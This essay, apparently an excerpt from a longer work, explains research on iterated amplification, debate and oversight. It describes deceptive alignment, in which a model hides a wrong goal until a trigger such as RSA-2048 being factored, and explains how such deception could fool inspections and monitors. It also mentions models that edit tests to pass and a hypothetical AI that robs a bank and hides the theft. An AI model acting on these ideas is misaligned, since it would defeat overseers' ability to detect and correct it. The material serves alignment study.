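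The tree could learn about people from outside sources, but Dai saw the same dilemma there. If it learns from people who see large amounts of information, something they see may corrupt them, and if they see only small pieces, their knowledge is incomplete.

In the discussion that followed, Dai gave the example of an AI that, when told to make money, secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know its user would object. Christiano regarded this as incompetence, but thought the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the theft because it expected the user to stop it. Saunders made a similar distinction between intent corrigibility, which means not deliberately working towards bad outcomes, and consequence corrigibility, which means producing outcomes that keep the user in control. Iterated amplification is meant to guarantee intent corrigibility in every case, but to achieve consequence corrigibility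 only on average.

The distinction partly answers the objection, because a literal-minded tree could still mean well. But a well-meaning AI would not be very useful if it robbed banks by mistake. Christiano hoped to find a small set of reasoning steps that would never introduce harmful optimisation and would let the tree understand users better as it grew. He also thought the bank example was easy enough that a competent agent would probably avoid the mistake.

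Saunders suggested that researchers could spend a long time working out in advance how to spot ambiguity and then train the overseers to do it. Dai replied that the overseers would then just be carrying out an algorithm, like "human transistors", and asked why nobody would program it instead. Christiano answered that the algorithm might be far too slow to run directly, whereas iterated amplification could train a fast approximation. Even small human judgements might also be more flexible than anything a programmer could write.

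Christiano called Dai's post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work. The post considerably weakens the case for low bandwidth. Saunders was unsure whether any intermediate bandwidth gives overseers enough information to be competent but too little to be corrupted, and nobody in the discussion identified one.

### A harmful program that no node recognises

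Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an objection that applies even if every node is safe and competent. A tree with pointers can carry out any computation, including a harmful one. An attacker who can't corrupt any node might still craft an input that leads the nodes, each working honestly, to run the attacker's program together.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report that contains a long list of rules and numbers. To understand the list, one node asks what the rule in #4 gives for #5, and a helper looks it up. Another node uses the result to choose the next rule. After thousands of such steps, the tree has run a program whose output is a misleading summary, even though each node has seen only a simple lookup.

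Langlois compared this to return-oriented programming, a method of attacking ordinary software. The attacker makes the computer run fragments of the existing program in a different order, without adding any instructions. Enough fragments can often carry out any computation, even though the original programmer wrote nothing harmful. Langlois suspected that any tree useful for answering general questions would be vulnerable to something similar. Limiting its budget wouldn't solve the problem, because a harmful program may not need many steps.

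A tree that can run any program won't necessarily run whatever program an input describes. Well-trained nodes might describe the rules in a report without following them, just as a person can read a recipe without cooking it. Langlois's evidence is that computer systems often turn out to be able to run arbitrary programs though nobody designed them to. This makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how hard it would be to find an input that exploits a particular tree.

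Saunders added that limiting what each node sees may make such inputs harder to notice. A person reading the whole report might wonder why it contains so many rules, but would have no reason to if they only looked up one number. Ought suggested that other nodes could examine a record of the tree's work, but in a low-bandwidth tree they would also see only small pieces of it.

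## Whether the overseer can know what the trained model knows

Even if no copy in the tree ever made a mistake or was corrupted by a message, iterated amplification would still run a model trained to imitate the tree, not the tree itself. Training evaluates the model only on its answers, and a model can give the right answers for reasons that will later lead it to give terrible ones.

### How a different goal gets in

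The problem arises in distillation. The model X learns only from the team's final answers, so any internal process that produces the same answers does equally well. This lets X find shortcuts, but it also means that training doesn't determine X's goals.

A model that has learned to prefer the cheaper transit design is a mild case, because it doesn't hide the preference, and a training city where the expensive design is better would expose it. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a worse case, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Suppose X picks up a slightly wrong goal early on, then becomes capable enough to work out from its inputs what the trainers reward. It may start giving the answers they want to get through training with its goal intact. Training can't correct the goal, because the answers are already correct, and the model may behave very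 differently once it concludes that training is over.

Christiano's extreme example is a model that behaves well until it learns that someone has factored RSA-2048. This number is a 617-digit product of two large primes, and nobody could factor it when he chose it. No training question would contain the factors, so the model would pass every test, no matter how many the trainers gave it.

Iterated amplification makes the problem harder to contain because X also helps produce the next round's answers, so a deceptive X would help train its own successor.

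Nobody knows how likely this is. Hubinger thinks it's entirely possible that the way neural networks learn happens to discourage such goals, but says researchers don't understand these tendencies well. There is some evidence that what a model learns can spread beyond its training tasks. According to Li and colleagues, models trained in slightly faulty coding environments often learn to cheat by editing the tests, and some have gone on to behave dishonestly in unrelated settings. But the training signal there was faulty, so this doesn't show that a model will learn a bad goal from a good signal.

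### Informed oversight

One partial remedy is an overseer smarter than the model. Iterated amplification provides one, since a person with several copies of the model should be more capable than one copy. But a smarter overseer can still lack information the model has. In another of Christiano's examples, a fiction-writing model copies a story from an existing book. The overseer can't search every book, so it may reward the story even if it judges literature better than the model does. Informed oversight is the problem of ensuring that the overseer knows everything the model knows about how good a proposed action is.

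Let U(a) be the true value of action a. The overseer can't observe this, so it gives the reward

r(a) = E[U(a)]

where the expectation depends on the overseer's beliefs. Suppose an original story is worth 6 and a copied one is worth 1, but the copy looks like an 8 to anyone who doesn't recognise it. An uninformed overseer pays 8 for the copy and so trains the model to plagiarise. An overseer that knows what the model knows pays 1, and the model does better by writing its own story. If we trust the overseer's beliefs over both the model's and our own, we should expect whichever action earns more to be the better one.

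The overseer may not know everything the trained model knows, even if it has access to all of the model's training data. Training makes a huge number of small adjustments that give the model many abilities nobody designed. An overseer reasoning explicitly about the same data is not guaranteed to discover everything those adjustments put into the model.

Elizabeth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told Filan in a 2021 interview that an overseer that knew everything the model knows could easily catch deception, because it could ask whether the model was deceiving anyone or doing something people wouldn't be happy with. Barnes was less certain that the overseer needs to know everything, and hoped it doesn't. This seems right, because an overseer could perhaps recognise a harmful plan without understanding all the chemistry the model knows. But someone would have to show that the parts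 it doesn't understand are harmless.

### Looking for the worst case

Informed oversight only helps with what the model does while the overseer is watching. During training, the RSA-2048 model might contain a rule that will make it act against its users later, without yet planning anything. Even an overseer that knew all the model's current thoughts could then miss the danger.

Adversarial training looks for such rules directly. A second model, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the first model behave unacceptably. The program trains the first model to behave well on those inputs, and the search starts again. But to show that the RSA-2048 model is dangerous, the adversary would have to factor the number.

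Christiano's solution, called relaxed adversarial training, lets the adversary describe a situation without producing it, for example "the model sees that someone has factored RSA-2048". The overseer then examines the model's internal workings to judge what it would do in that situation. The method must limit what the adversary may describe, because no model can behave acceptably in "a situation where the model kills everyone".

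The method depends on interpretability tools, which help work out what a neural network is doing from its internal activity. People wouldn't have to understand the whole network, because the tools are for the overseer, which becomes more capable as the model does. But the adversary has to find every serious weakness, and its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

### Inspecting the model as it trains

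Hubinger turned these ideas into a complete proposal, which he calls imitative amplification with intermittent oversight. He writes Amp(M) for a person answering questions with access to the model M. Training then goes as follows:

1. Amp(M) answers questions, and M learns to imitate the answers.
2. Whenever the model that helps the person is about to change, Amp(M) inspects M. It uses interpretability tools and deliberate attacks to look for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour.
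3. If M passes, it becomes the person's new helper, and the cycle repeats. If it fails, the developers fix the problem or look for another approach.

The overseer has to inspect the model regularly to catch deception early, because a model that has become deceptive may start hiding the signs. The overseer has an advantage, since it is always at least as strong as any system that M has learned to imitate.

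However, M could become stronger than the system it imitates by finding a more compact way to do the same work. It has to do this to some extent, or the method would need too much compute to be competitive. Even an overseer stronger than M might miss a deception, because hiding one could be easier than finding it.

Hubinger therefore suggests checking for a property that rules out deception and is easier to verify, such as myopia. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, and ignores the answer's consequences. A model that isn't myopic might simplify its answers to make the person using them easier to predict, which would raise its imitation score but make it less useful.

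In a second version, the program trains M on the overseer's verdict as well as on the answers. It tries to minimise

imitation error + λ × (Amp(M)'s estimate of the risk of catastrophe)

where λ is a weight that the developers choose. This might prevent deception from developing, whereas an inspection can only detect it afterwards. But it also rewards M for anything that lowers the estimate, and fooling the overseer would do so too. The first version has a more practical weakness, which is that training may produce models so hard to interpret that none ever passes.

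### What it would mean to know everything the model knows

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* calls an overseer ascription universal if it knows, in effect, everything a simpler system knows. Christiano believes that whether iterated amplification is aligned largely depends on whether HCH has this property.

A model that predicts the results of poker games might find a few rules that fit past games, such as that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he lies. HCH can look at the same games, check that the rule makes their results more likely, and draw the same conclusions from it. Another model might simulate every atom in the room. Its simulation may determine whether Bob is about to lie, although nothing in the program refers to Bob. To know what this model knows, HCH has to discover which patterns of atoms correspond to people, perhaps by testing different interpretations against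 facts it already knows.

To make this precise, Christiano needs a way to compare the overseer's beliefs with the model's. We can ask the overseer what it believes, but a model might lie, so he allows any reasonable method of inferring the model's beliefs. For example, if a program outputs 1 for 113327 and would have output 0 if the number weren't prime, we can say that the program knows it is prime. A method isn't reasonable if it does the hard reasoning itself, so we can't say that a program that always answers yes knows that Fermat's last theorem is true.

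Let 𝔼 stand for our own expectations and 𝔼ᴬ for the overseer's. The overseer dominates the model if, for any quantity X and any information Φ about what the two of them believe,

𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ]

An overseer dominates a model if we always adopt the overseer's estimate, even after learning the model's. Suppose the overseer thinks a story is 90% likely to be original, and the model's internal activity suggests 5%. If the overseer dominates the model, we stay at 90%, because we trust the overseer to have considered whatever led the model to 5%. If the 5% would make us suspect plagiarism, the overseer isn't universal from our point of view.

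No single overseer can dominate every possible program, so Christiano lets the overseer grow with the system it oversees. Ideally, the overseer would only need to be slightly more powerful than that system. It may also get access to the system's internal workings. Christiano doubted that any of the practical designs he listed would be universal without further mechanisms.

The definition depends on who is trusting the overseer. Google's engineers might reasonably trust an overseer that a user with different beliefs does not. The definition also conflicts with security amplification, whose low-bandwidth overseers see so little at a time that we know things a tree of them doesn't. Christiano thought we could judge the tree from a similarly limited point of view, but this leaves open whether that point of view is good enough to keep us safe.

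The overseer could also miss dangerous thinking that takes place outside the finished model. If the training process computed when to betray people and stored the result as a list of responses, the finished model would just look up its next move. We might not say that such a list believes anything, so the overseer has to know what the whole training process knows.

Universality might also help against harmful programs that run inside the tree, like those Langlois described. Christiano suggested that the tree could check records of its own work for manipulation. If a harmful program contains knowledge of how it will mislead the user, a universal checker would have that knowledge too. The checker only has to answer yes or no, so voting should work better here than for open-ended decisions.

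### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, a problem that threatens any overseer that learns from step-by-step arguments. They had tested debate using debaters who knew a lot of physics and judges who knew little. They could fix some of the tricks debaters used. For example, to stop a debater from changing the meaning of an earlier statement, an AI version of debate could save a copy of the debater at that point and question the copy later. They found no fix for obfuscated arguments.

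A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and supports their answer, then defend it in the same way. If the answer is wrong, the chance that 20 such independent subclaims are all true is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. But both sides may be unable to say which ones are false.

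Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, and the honest debater argues from a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some N and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but working out which one would be a step towards factoring the number. If the argument divides the range ten times, a debater who guesses at each step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the error. Otherwise, the judge checks a true statement.

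The dishonest debater can also say that the honest argument has a mistake somewhere. The two situations look almost the same to the judge, because every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is nearly every step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. Their physics debates were more worrying, because they could build obfuscated arguments for all of the questions they studied, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The honest arguments were also long. Two had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side.

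This happens because experts often know an answer through concepts and experience that a layperson doesn't share. Without these, the argument becomes far longer and no longer resembles the expert's reasoning, so the expert may not be able to spot an error in it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI: a computation can be short for an AI system but have a human-checkable version so long that the system could never write it out. Exploring only part of that version takes less work but allows obfuscated arguments.

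### When an untrusted model chooses the pieces

Barnes and Christiano described the problem as an "important quantitative limitation for both IDA and Debate". In HCH, a person who wants the truth chooses the subquestions, so nobody sets out to hide a flaw. In iterated amplification, a model chooses most of them. If it has learned to produce subquestions that people accept, or has a goal of misleading them, it can choose ones that all look sound.

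Suppose a model presents an argument with 1,000 steps, of which exactly one is wrong, and nobody can tell which. An honest helper who gets one of these steps should reply that it is 99.9% likely to be right. If the node above treats each reply as a yes, it accepts a false conclusion. If it multiplies the probabilities, it gets 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about a 37% chance that every step is right, when the correct probability is zero. Asking more copies of the helper doesn't fix this, because they can't tell which step is wrong either.

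This also matters for the inspections. The question "Is this model deceptive?" is far too large for one person, so Amp(M) has to split it up. If the helper that suggests the split is deceptive, every part of the inspection can find no sign of deception.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a large argument only if random checks would reveal its flaws, so it must either be not too large or be robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many errors. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

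### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which nobody has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they continue with that subclaim. At the end, a person judges a claim simple enough to check.

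Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob says that her conclusion is false and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. If Alice bets that he has underestimated one, she gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she earns

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

So Alice gains nothing from obfuscation. If all ten subclaims are true and she knows it, she always wins 0.1 from the same bet. Rewards also increase in later rounds, so an honest Alice gains more from finally exposing Bob than she lost earlier.

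With 1,000 subclaims, however, Bob could reject a true conclusion by lowering each estimate by only a thousandth, and Alice would win almost nothing for exposing him. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be ρ-stable, which means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of changing from its correct answer, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. If two thirds of a set of studies support a drug and the claim is that most do, ρ is 4. If 1,000 steps must all be correct, ρ is 1,000.

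The guarantee has two parts. Let d be the number of rounds in which Alice splits a claim.

- If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can expect to earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by being honest, whatever Bob does.
- For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average earnings to at most p/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus a small error, where p is the fraction of questions she answers correctly. He needs more computation than she does, but only by a limited factor.

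With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, while an Alice who is right half the time earns at most 1/512 plus the error, so Alice has an incentive to be right.

The second part holds even if Alice's argument is unstable, so the protocol rejects fragile arguments whether they are true or false. This is cautious but gives up a lot. Barnes admired the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of the problem, which had always been to tell honest fragile arguments from dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AI systems could give computer-checkable proofs of mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. They also proved that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. Whether weaker conditions would be enough is an open question. Independence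 can also be hard to judge, because ten newspaper reports may all repeat the same press release.

The proof has other limits. Bob's work grows by a factor of about 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob using the correct answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training will find him. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors found and corrected.

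The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob have the same abilities. In a discussion of the result, one of the protocol's designers said that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against, so Bob needs to know what Alice knows. The protocol therefore still needs a well-informed overseer, but it gives the job of knowing what one AI system knows to another AI system. This is easier to arrange if both are copies of the same model.

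### A guarantee for every question

The sampling protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 covers the same stable problems with stronger guarantees. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, and honesty is rewarded only on average over many questions. In the newer protocol, each player's best strategy on every question is to be honest, whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

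Bob no longer estimates probabilities. He gives each subclaim a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible, and this smallest sum is ρ. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses for making a fragile argument. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, so if the conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking an error.

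If 66 of 99 papers support a claim, at least 17 of them must be wrong to overturn the majority, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17. The weights add up to about 3.9, so Bob's chance is again roughly one in four. In a proof with 1,000 essential steps, every step gets a weight of 1, and his chance falls to one in 1,000. Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which step is wrong.

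To do much better, a protocol would have to use more than people's verdicts. Classical results about interactive proofs get past similar barriers by using the details of the computation being checked. Doing the same here would mean reading human judgement as if it were code, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

Amplification could adopt the same rule and reject splits that a single error would ruin, but this would exclude much of what it is meant to do. In the permutation task, for example, H needs both of X's answers about σ⁶ to be right. The method worked there because X could learn to answer each subquestion reliably, whereas nobody can reliably answer the subquestions that make up an obfuscated argument.

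### Judges who make mistakes

These theorems treat the person's final verdict as correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies what happens when the person can also make mistakes while checking. In its example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule by checking randomly chosen requirements. If one of 20 requirements is broken, each check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it, and the faulty schedule passes 60 checks about 5% of the time. But if the organiser wrongly judges a satisfied requirement to be broken in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule passes all 60 only about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰).

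Smaller checks can help if they make mistakes rare enough. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc give conditions under which several small checks meet a reliability target that one large check misses for the same total effort. But their simulations used language models in place of people, so they don't show how often people would make mistakes.

Mistakes that always go in the same direction are worse. Suppose judges tend to believe any claim that sounds positive. Alice can write her subclaims to exploit this. Bob must then either contradict the judge or give inconsistent estimates, and he loses either way. Amplification has the same weakness, since every copy of Hugh shares his biases.

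### Knowledge without an argument

There may be no useful argument for some of what a model knows. Barnes told Filan that debate works badly, or at least very inefficiently, for rules a model relies on because they worked on all its training data. To check such a rule, the judge would have to go through the data again every time a similar question came up.

For example, a model that has learned from millions of medical scans might recognise a disease from a faint pattern across the whole image. It could be right almost every time and still have no list of steps that a doctor could verify. Amplification wouldn't solve this, because splitting the image into small regions would destroy the pattern. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people would have to find a way to trust what such a model has learned from its data, since they can't check its reasoning case by case.

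## Searching for hypotheses with amplified humans as judges

Training a neural network amounts to searching a huge space of possible networks for one that scores well, which is how a model can learn a pattern in medical scans that no doctor could describe. A tree of people who reason in small steps does no comparable search unless the people start one themselves.

### The best candidate out of ten million

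Suppose a judge scores proposed answers from 0 to 100. The best honest answers get 95, but one candidate in a million contains a trick that makes the judge give it 100. Someone who compares 100 random candidates has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one with a trick, so the winner will almost certainly be honest. Someone who compares ten million will include about ten with tricks, and one of those will almost certainly win. The judge is equally good in both cases, but the larger search is more likely to find the judge's mistakes, just as it is more likely to find good answers.

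Another danger, when the candidates are programs, is that the winning program may run its own search for plans, with its own measure of a good plan. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, coined the term mesa-optimisation for cases where a learned model is itself an optimiser. If the winning program is deceptively aligned, judges can't infer its aims from its high score.

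In *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019), Christiano imagined a magic box called Opt that takes a program U, which assigns a number to every string of n bits, and returns the string with the highest number. Trying every string would take 2ⁿ evaluations of U, but Opt uses only as much computation as n evaluations. For n = 100, that is 100 evaluations instead of about 10³⁰.

Two calls to this box would be enough to build a powerful AI. The first finds a program M that predicts a large amount of sensor data, including a reward signal. The second finds a policy π, a program for choosing actions, that earns a high reward when it interacts with M. If π plans far ahead and can't easily tamper with the reward, it may gain influence over the world to earn more reward. Christiano's challenge was to use the same box to build an AI that is equally capable but works for its users, with nearly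 the same resources.

Iterated amplification doesn't obviously meet this challenge, because each round has a new objective and needs another call. The extra calls might be acceptable if every model were twice the size of its overseer, since n + n/2 + n/4 + … is only 2n. But Christiano thought a solution would more likely avoid anything like amplification. Real training suits amplification better, because it improves a model in small steps, and the current version can help judge the next. He still thought that if nobody could align Opt, this would be slightly bad news for machine learning, since a single training step is much like generating options and keeping the best.

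### Searches a safe tree would have to forbid

The definition of HCH allows Hugh to start a large search. He could follow written instructions for a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to candidate plans, keeps the ones that score well and repeats. Yudkowsky expected that a tree searching this way for plans its own members approve of would end up manipulating them. This would be one of the harmful kinds of optimisation Christiano wants people to avoid when they combine the copies.

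In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski concludes that the people in HCH must follow restrictions such as "don't simulate unrestricted search in large hypothesis spaces". Nobody has worked out all the restrictions. They can't ban all search, because even Hugh's chess method tries every legal move. That search is harmless because the test for checkmate gives the right answer for every move. A sensible rule would depend on how large the space is and how reliable the test is. For a question about economic policy, people may not know how reliable their test is until a search has found a bad answer that passes it.

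How limiting the ban is depends on whether careful reasoning can eventually reach whatever a search would find. Christiano pointed out that copies who can't work out a solution could generate guesses and check each one. The task then is to judge securely whether a proposed solution is good, and the judge could be a whole tree much larger than the search. However, he admitted that the search might turn up an attack on the judge. His critic in this exchange replied that the scheme just passes the alignment problem, no easier than before, to whoever designs the overall procedure.

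The history of machine learning suggests that a strict ban on search would sacrifice a lot of capability. Programmers spent decades trying to write rules for recognising objects in photographs, and trained networks now do it far better. Iterated amplification does use search during distillation, but only to find a model that reproduces the tree's answers, so the search doesn't select for discoveries the tree can't make.

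### What a model learns but does not report

In June 2020, Christiano described a kind of knowledge that the tree may lack. Suppose a model is trained to predict what Alice will say next. It may do this by representing her thoughts, because they explain her words. The model's trainers can compare its predictions with what she says, but they can't check a description of her thoughts. Training therefore rewards the model for representing her thoughts accurately but not for reporting them.

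Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it during training, or if a model that learns something checkable also provides it automatically. For example, the simplest model that predicts tomorrow correctly might also predict next month. All other information is inaccessible. This may include how much money you really have, even though you can check the balance on your bank statement, and whether a convincing argument is correct.

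Developers could train the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts by rewarding plausible, consistent answers. They would want it to put its picture of her mind into words, but it might instead learn to predict which answer will please the trainer. This could be simpler to learn, because the model only has to replace "Is Alice happy?" with "Which answer will get the highest score?", a question it can already answer. It would also score at least as well as an honest model, because it would give the true answer where people can check and the answer they expect where they are mistaken.

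For example, a company that decides everything by quick tests of measurable results might sell more each month while its code becomes impossible to maintain and its customers lose patience. A rival that understood these hidden problems would eventually beat it. Christiano worried that people who rely on accessible information will lose out to AI systems in the same way. The competition would also be unequal, because to get a good future, people need to know about particular things, such as whether others are really flourishing. A dangerous AI could pursue any long-term goal, so it needs only one whose success it can predict.

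HCH is vulnerable to this problem because its steps have to make sense to people. Demski gives the example of a future language model that predicts text using concepts no human has. A safe HCH could never use those concepts. Demski argues that if a model trained by iterated amplification did use them, we should worry that it had failed to approximate HCH.

More copies would only partly help. A tree can test a proposed pattern on a million scans by having each copy look at one scan and then adding up the results. But somebody has to propose the pattern first, and a trained network may have found one that nobody has thought of.

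For reasons like these, Christiano did not think it very plausible that amplification or debate could be a complete solution by itself. He still called iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy to develop. A later reviewer of his argument was more pessimistic, and thought any method for obtaining the missing information would likely either open a new route for attacks or make the system perform worse in some other way.

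### Letting a search propose and people judge

A month later, in *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano suggested a way to give people the benefits of a large search without relying on a neural network to decide which ideas make sense. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the data, and it determines which explanation they prefer when several fit equally well. Christiano wanted to use a person's prior instead of a neural network's, which is implicit and depends on technical details such as which solution training finds most easily.

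Let D be a set of past questions x with known answers y, and let D\* be a set of new questions. For example, D might contain forecasting questions about the last few years, and D\* might contain questions about the next few. If D is small, an expert can read all of it and then answer a random sample of the questions in D\*. A model can learn to imitate those answers and then answer the rest of D\*. The model then only has to handle questions like the ones it trained on, and the expert decides how to apply the lessons of D to D\*.

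If D contains billions of examples, no expert can read it. Christiano therefore adds Z, a few pages of background material that people can take as given. Z might contain methods for extending trends and estimates such as "each infected person infects two to three others". People judge how plausible Z is before seeing any data. They also judge how likely each answer would be if Z were true. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, and a program searches for the Z that maximises

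log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over every pair (x, y) in D. This is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form. The first term is higher if people find Z believable, and the second is higher if Z explains the data well. No person has to consider more than one example at a time. When the search is over, people use the winning Z to answer a sample of questions from D\*, and a model learns to imitate them.

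If Z were only a few pages long, the forecasts would be limited to what one person can do with a short briefing. Christiano therefore proposed that amplified people, or people judging a debate, supply both terms. Z could then be a whole library. To predict an answer, the team would find the relevant passages and split up the reasoning, so no single person would need to understand most of the library.

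This use of amplification is demanding because the team has to answer ordinary questions correctly and also judge how plausible an enormous body of claims is before seeing the evidence. Christiano thought the second task made the problem only slightly harder, because good answers already depend on a good prior.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explained a simpler version without amplification in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. The new name refers to imitating how people generalise from what they have learned to new cases.

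Barnes's example is a set of dog photographs. The people labelling them know what dogs are but can't identify every breed. All the huskies in the labelled set, D, happen to be standing on snow, but some in the unlabelled set, D\*, are on grass. An ordinary network might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a photo mean "husky", and then fail on the huskies in D\* that are on grass.

In imitative generalisation, Z is a set of written instructions for labelling photos. Suppose people give the sensible instruction below a prior probability of one in a thousand, and the one about pixels one in a million. Suppose also that, following either instruction, they would give the correct label a probability of 90% on each of 100 training photos. Using logarithms to base 10, the scores are:

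| Instruction in Z | log Prior(Z) | Fit to 100 photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf | −3 | −4.6 | −7.6 |
| A photo with many white pixels in the bottom half shows a husky | −6 | −4.6 | −10.6 |

The sensible instruction is chosen, although it doesn't fit the photos any better. A person then reads it, looks at a photo of a husky on grass and says that the photo probably shows a husky. Once people have labelled enough photos this way, a model can learn to label the rest of D\*.

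The prior gives less protection against a bad rule that fits the data better. If the pixel rule led people to give the correct labels a probability of 97% instead of 90%, its fit would rise to −1.3 and its total to −7.3, so it would win. With thousands of photos, an even smaller advantage per photo would be enough. People's sense of what is plausible therefore matters mainly when the data don't clearly favor one rule.

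Barnes points out that nobody would need this method for real dogs, because the labellers could use a guide to breeds. It would be useful where no guide exists and the pattern is too complicated for people to find by looking at examples.

The final model can also fail in ways that its training sample doesn't reveal. In the comments on *Learning the prior*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a model that trains on some number of answers and then gives ten times as many. If it trains on 1,000 answers, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being deliberately catastrophic, it has a 90% chance of getting through training without giving such an answer and a 63% chance of giving at least one in the next 10,000. Christiano accepted that the method only ensures good quality on average and would need something like adversarial training as well. But he replied that without a method like this, the overseer wouldn't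 know enough to recognise a bad answer.

### Where Z stops being readable

Some of what a network learns is hard to convey in words. People learn to recognise dogs more easily from pictures than from descriptions, and it is even less clear what written instructions could teach someone to predict how a protein folds. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photos. A purely written Z would have to explain to them how to find edges by doing arithmetic on individual pixels, which would take an enormous amount of text.

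Barnes therefore suggests that Z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, for example that neuron 327 detects dogs' ears. The blind labeller could run the network, see that the detectors for pointy ears and a fluffy coat are active, and conclude that the photo shows a husky. But a network that really detects snow would fit D equally well if its notes described it as a husky detector. To reject it, people would have to examine its structure and notice that ears and fur don't affect the result. This seems possible for a small network, but people may not understand a large one well enough to notice.

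Christiano first expected a complete Z to be far larger than the network it competes with, perhaps trillions of words long. A second model would represent Z by producing any requested part of it. Having that model return just the next word would probably not work, so he proposed a tree in which each object refers to slightly simpler ones, down to objects that a person can read directly. He later moved away from this kind of massive compression, partly because a flaw could go unnoticed in a Z that no one can inspect in full, as it can in an obfuscated argument.

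Z could also hide an optimiser. Part of an annotated network might search for plans of its own while its notes describe something harmless. The commenter Charlie Steiner worried that a large written Z could carry information in patterns that people can't understand. Christiano replied that Z should stay readable, because its only use is to help people make predictions. That is convincing if Z is a few pages long, but if Z is so large that only a tree of people and models can read it, someone would still have to show that the tree could detect a hidden optimiser.

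Christiano's concern about hidden optimisers goes back to an argument about universal priors, which give some weight to every possible program. Programs that directly explain the data compete with programs that contain an intelligent agent trying to predict it. Such an agent can reason about which worlds are likely, so it may start with better assumptions than those in the crude universal prior. It might predict accurately for a long time, then give false predictions when they serve its own aims. Christiano hoped that such agents would have no advantage if the system started with a good enough prior. But a commenter asked how anyone could safely learn that prior with a neural network whose own prior might already favour these agents.

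This argument about hidden agents is theoretical and remains disputed. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* recounts first rejecting the argument and later finding it somewhat more persuasive. The original objection was that if an ideal predictor takes seriously the possibility of living in a simulation, we should too, and nothing has attacked the predictor.

Even a safe and readable Z might lead to worse predictions than an ordinary network, because someone who reads Z has never practised on D, and years of practice can teach people skills they can't put into words. Finding Z is also hard, because text can't be adjusted in the small, continuous steps used to train a network. Christiano suggested having people propose and vary hypotheses, training a model to imitate them, and searching among the proposals that model would make. He was fairly optimistic about these engineering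 problems but said his post was far from a convincing argument that the approach is feasible.

### From a readable Z to the network's own knowledge

In the comments, Christiano came to expect that the best Z would be about as large as the network's parameters, because the network is already a compressed summary of D and Z only has to match it. But then Z would probably look quite a lot like the network's weights, and he wondered whether he had merely restated the original problem. If people have to understand something so similar to the network, they might as well try to get the network to report what it represents.

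By the time Filan interviewed him in 2021, Christiano had left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). That December, ARC presented the reporting problem under the name eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may represent the theft internally even though the video looks normal.

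ARC considers adding a reporter, a component that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developers want a reporter that translates what the system represents, but they may get one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers whenever people know the truth, so examples labelled by people can't distinguish them. The questions about Alice's thoughts raised the same problem, but here someone could in principle go and check the diamond.

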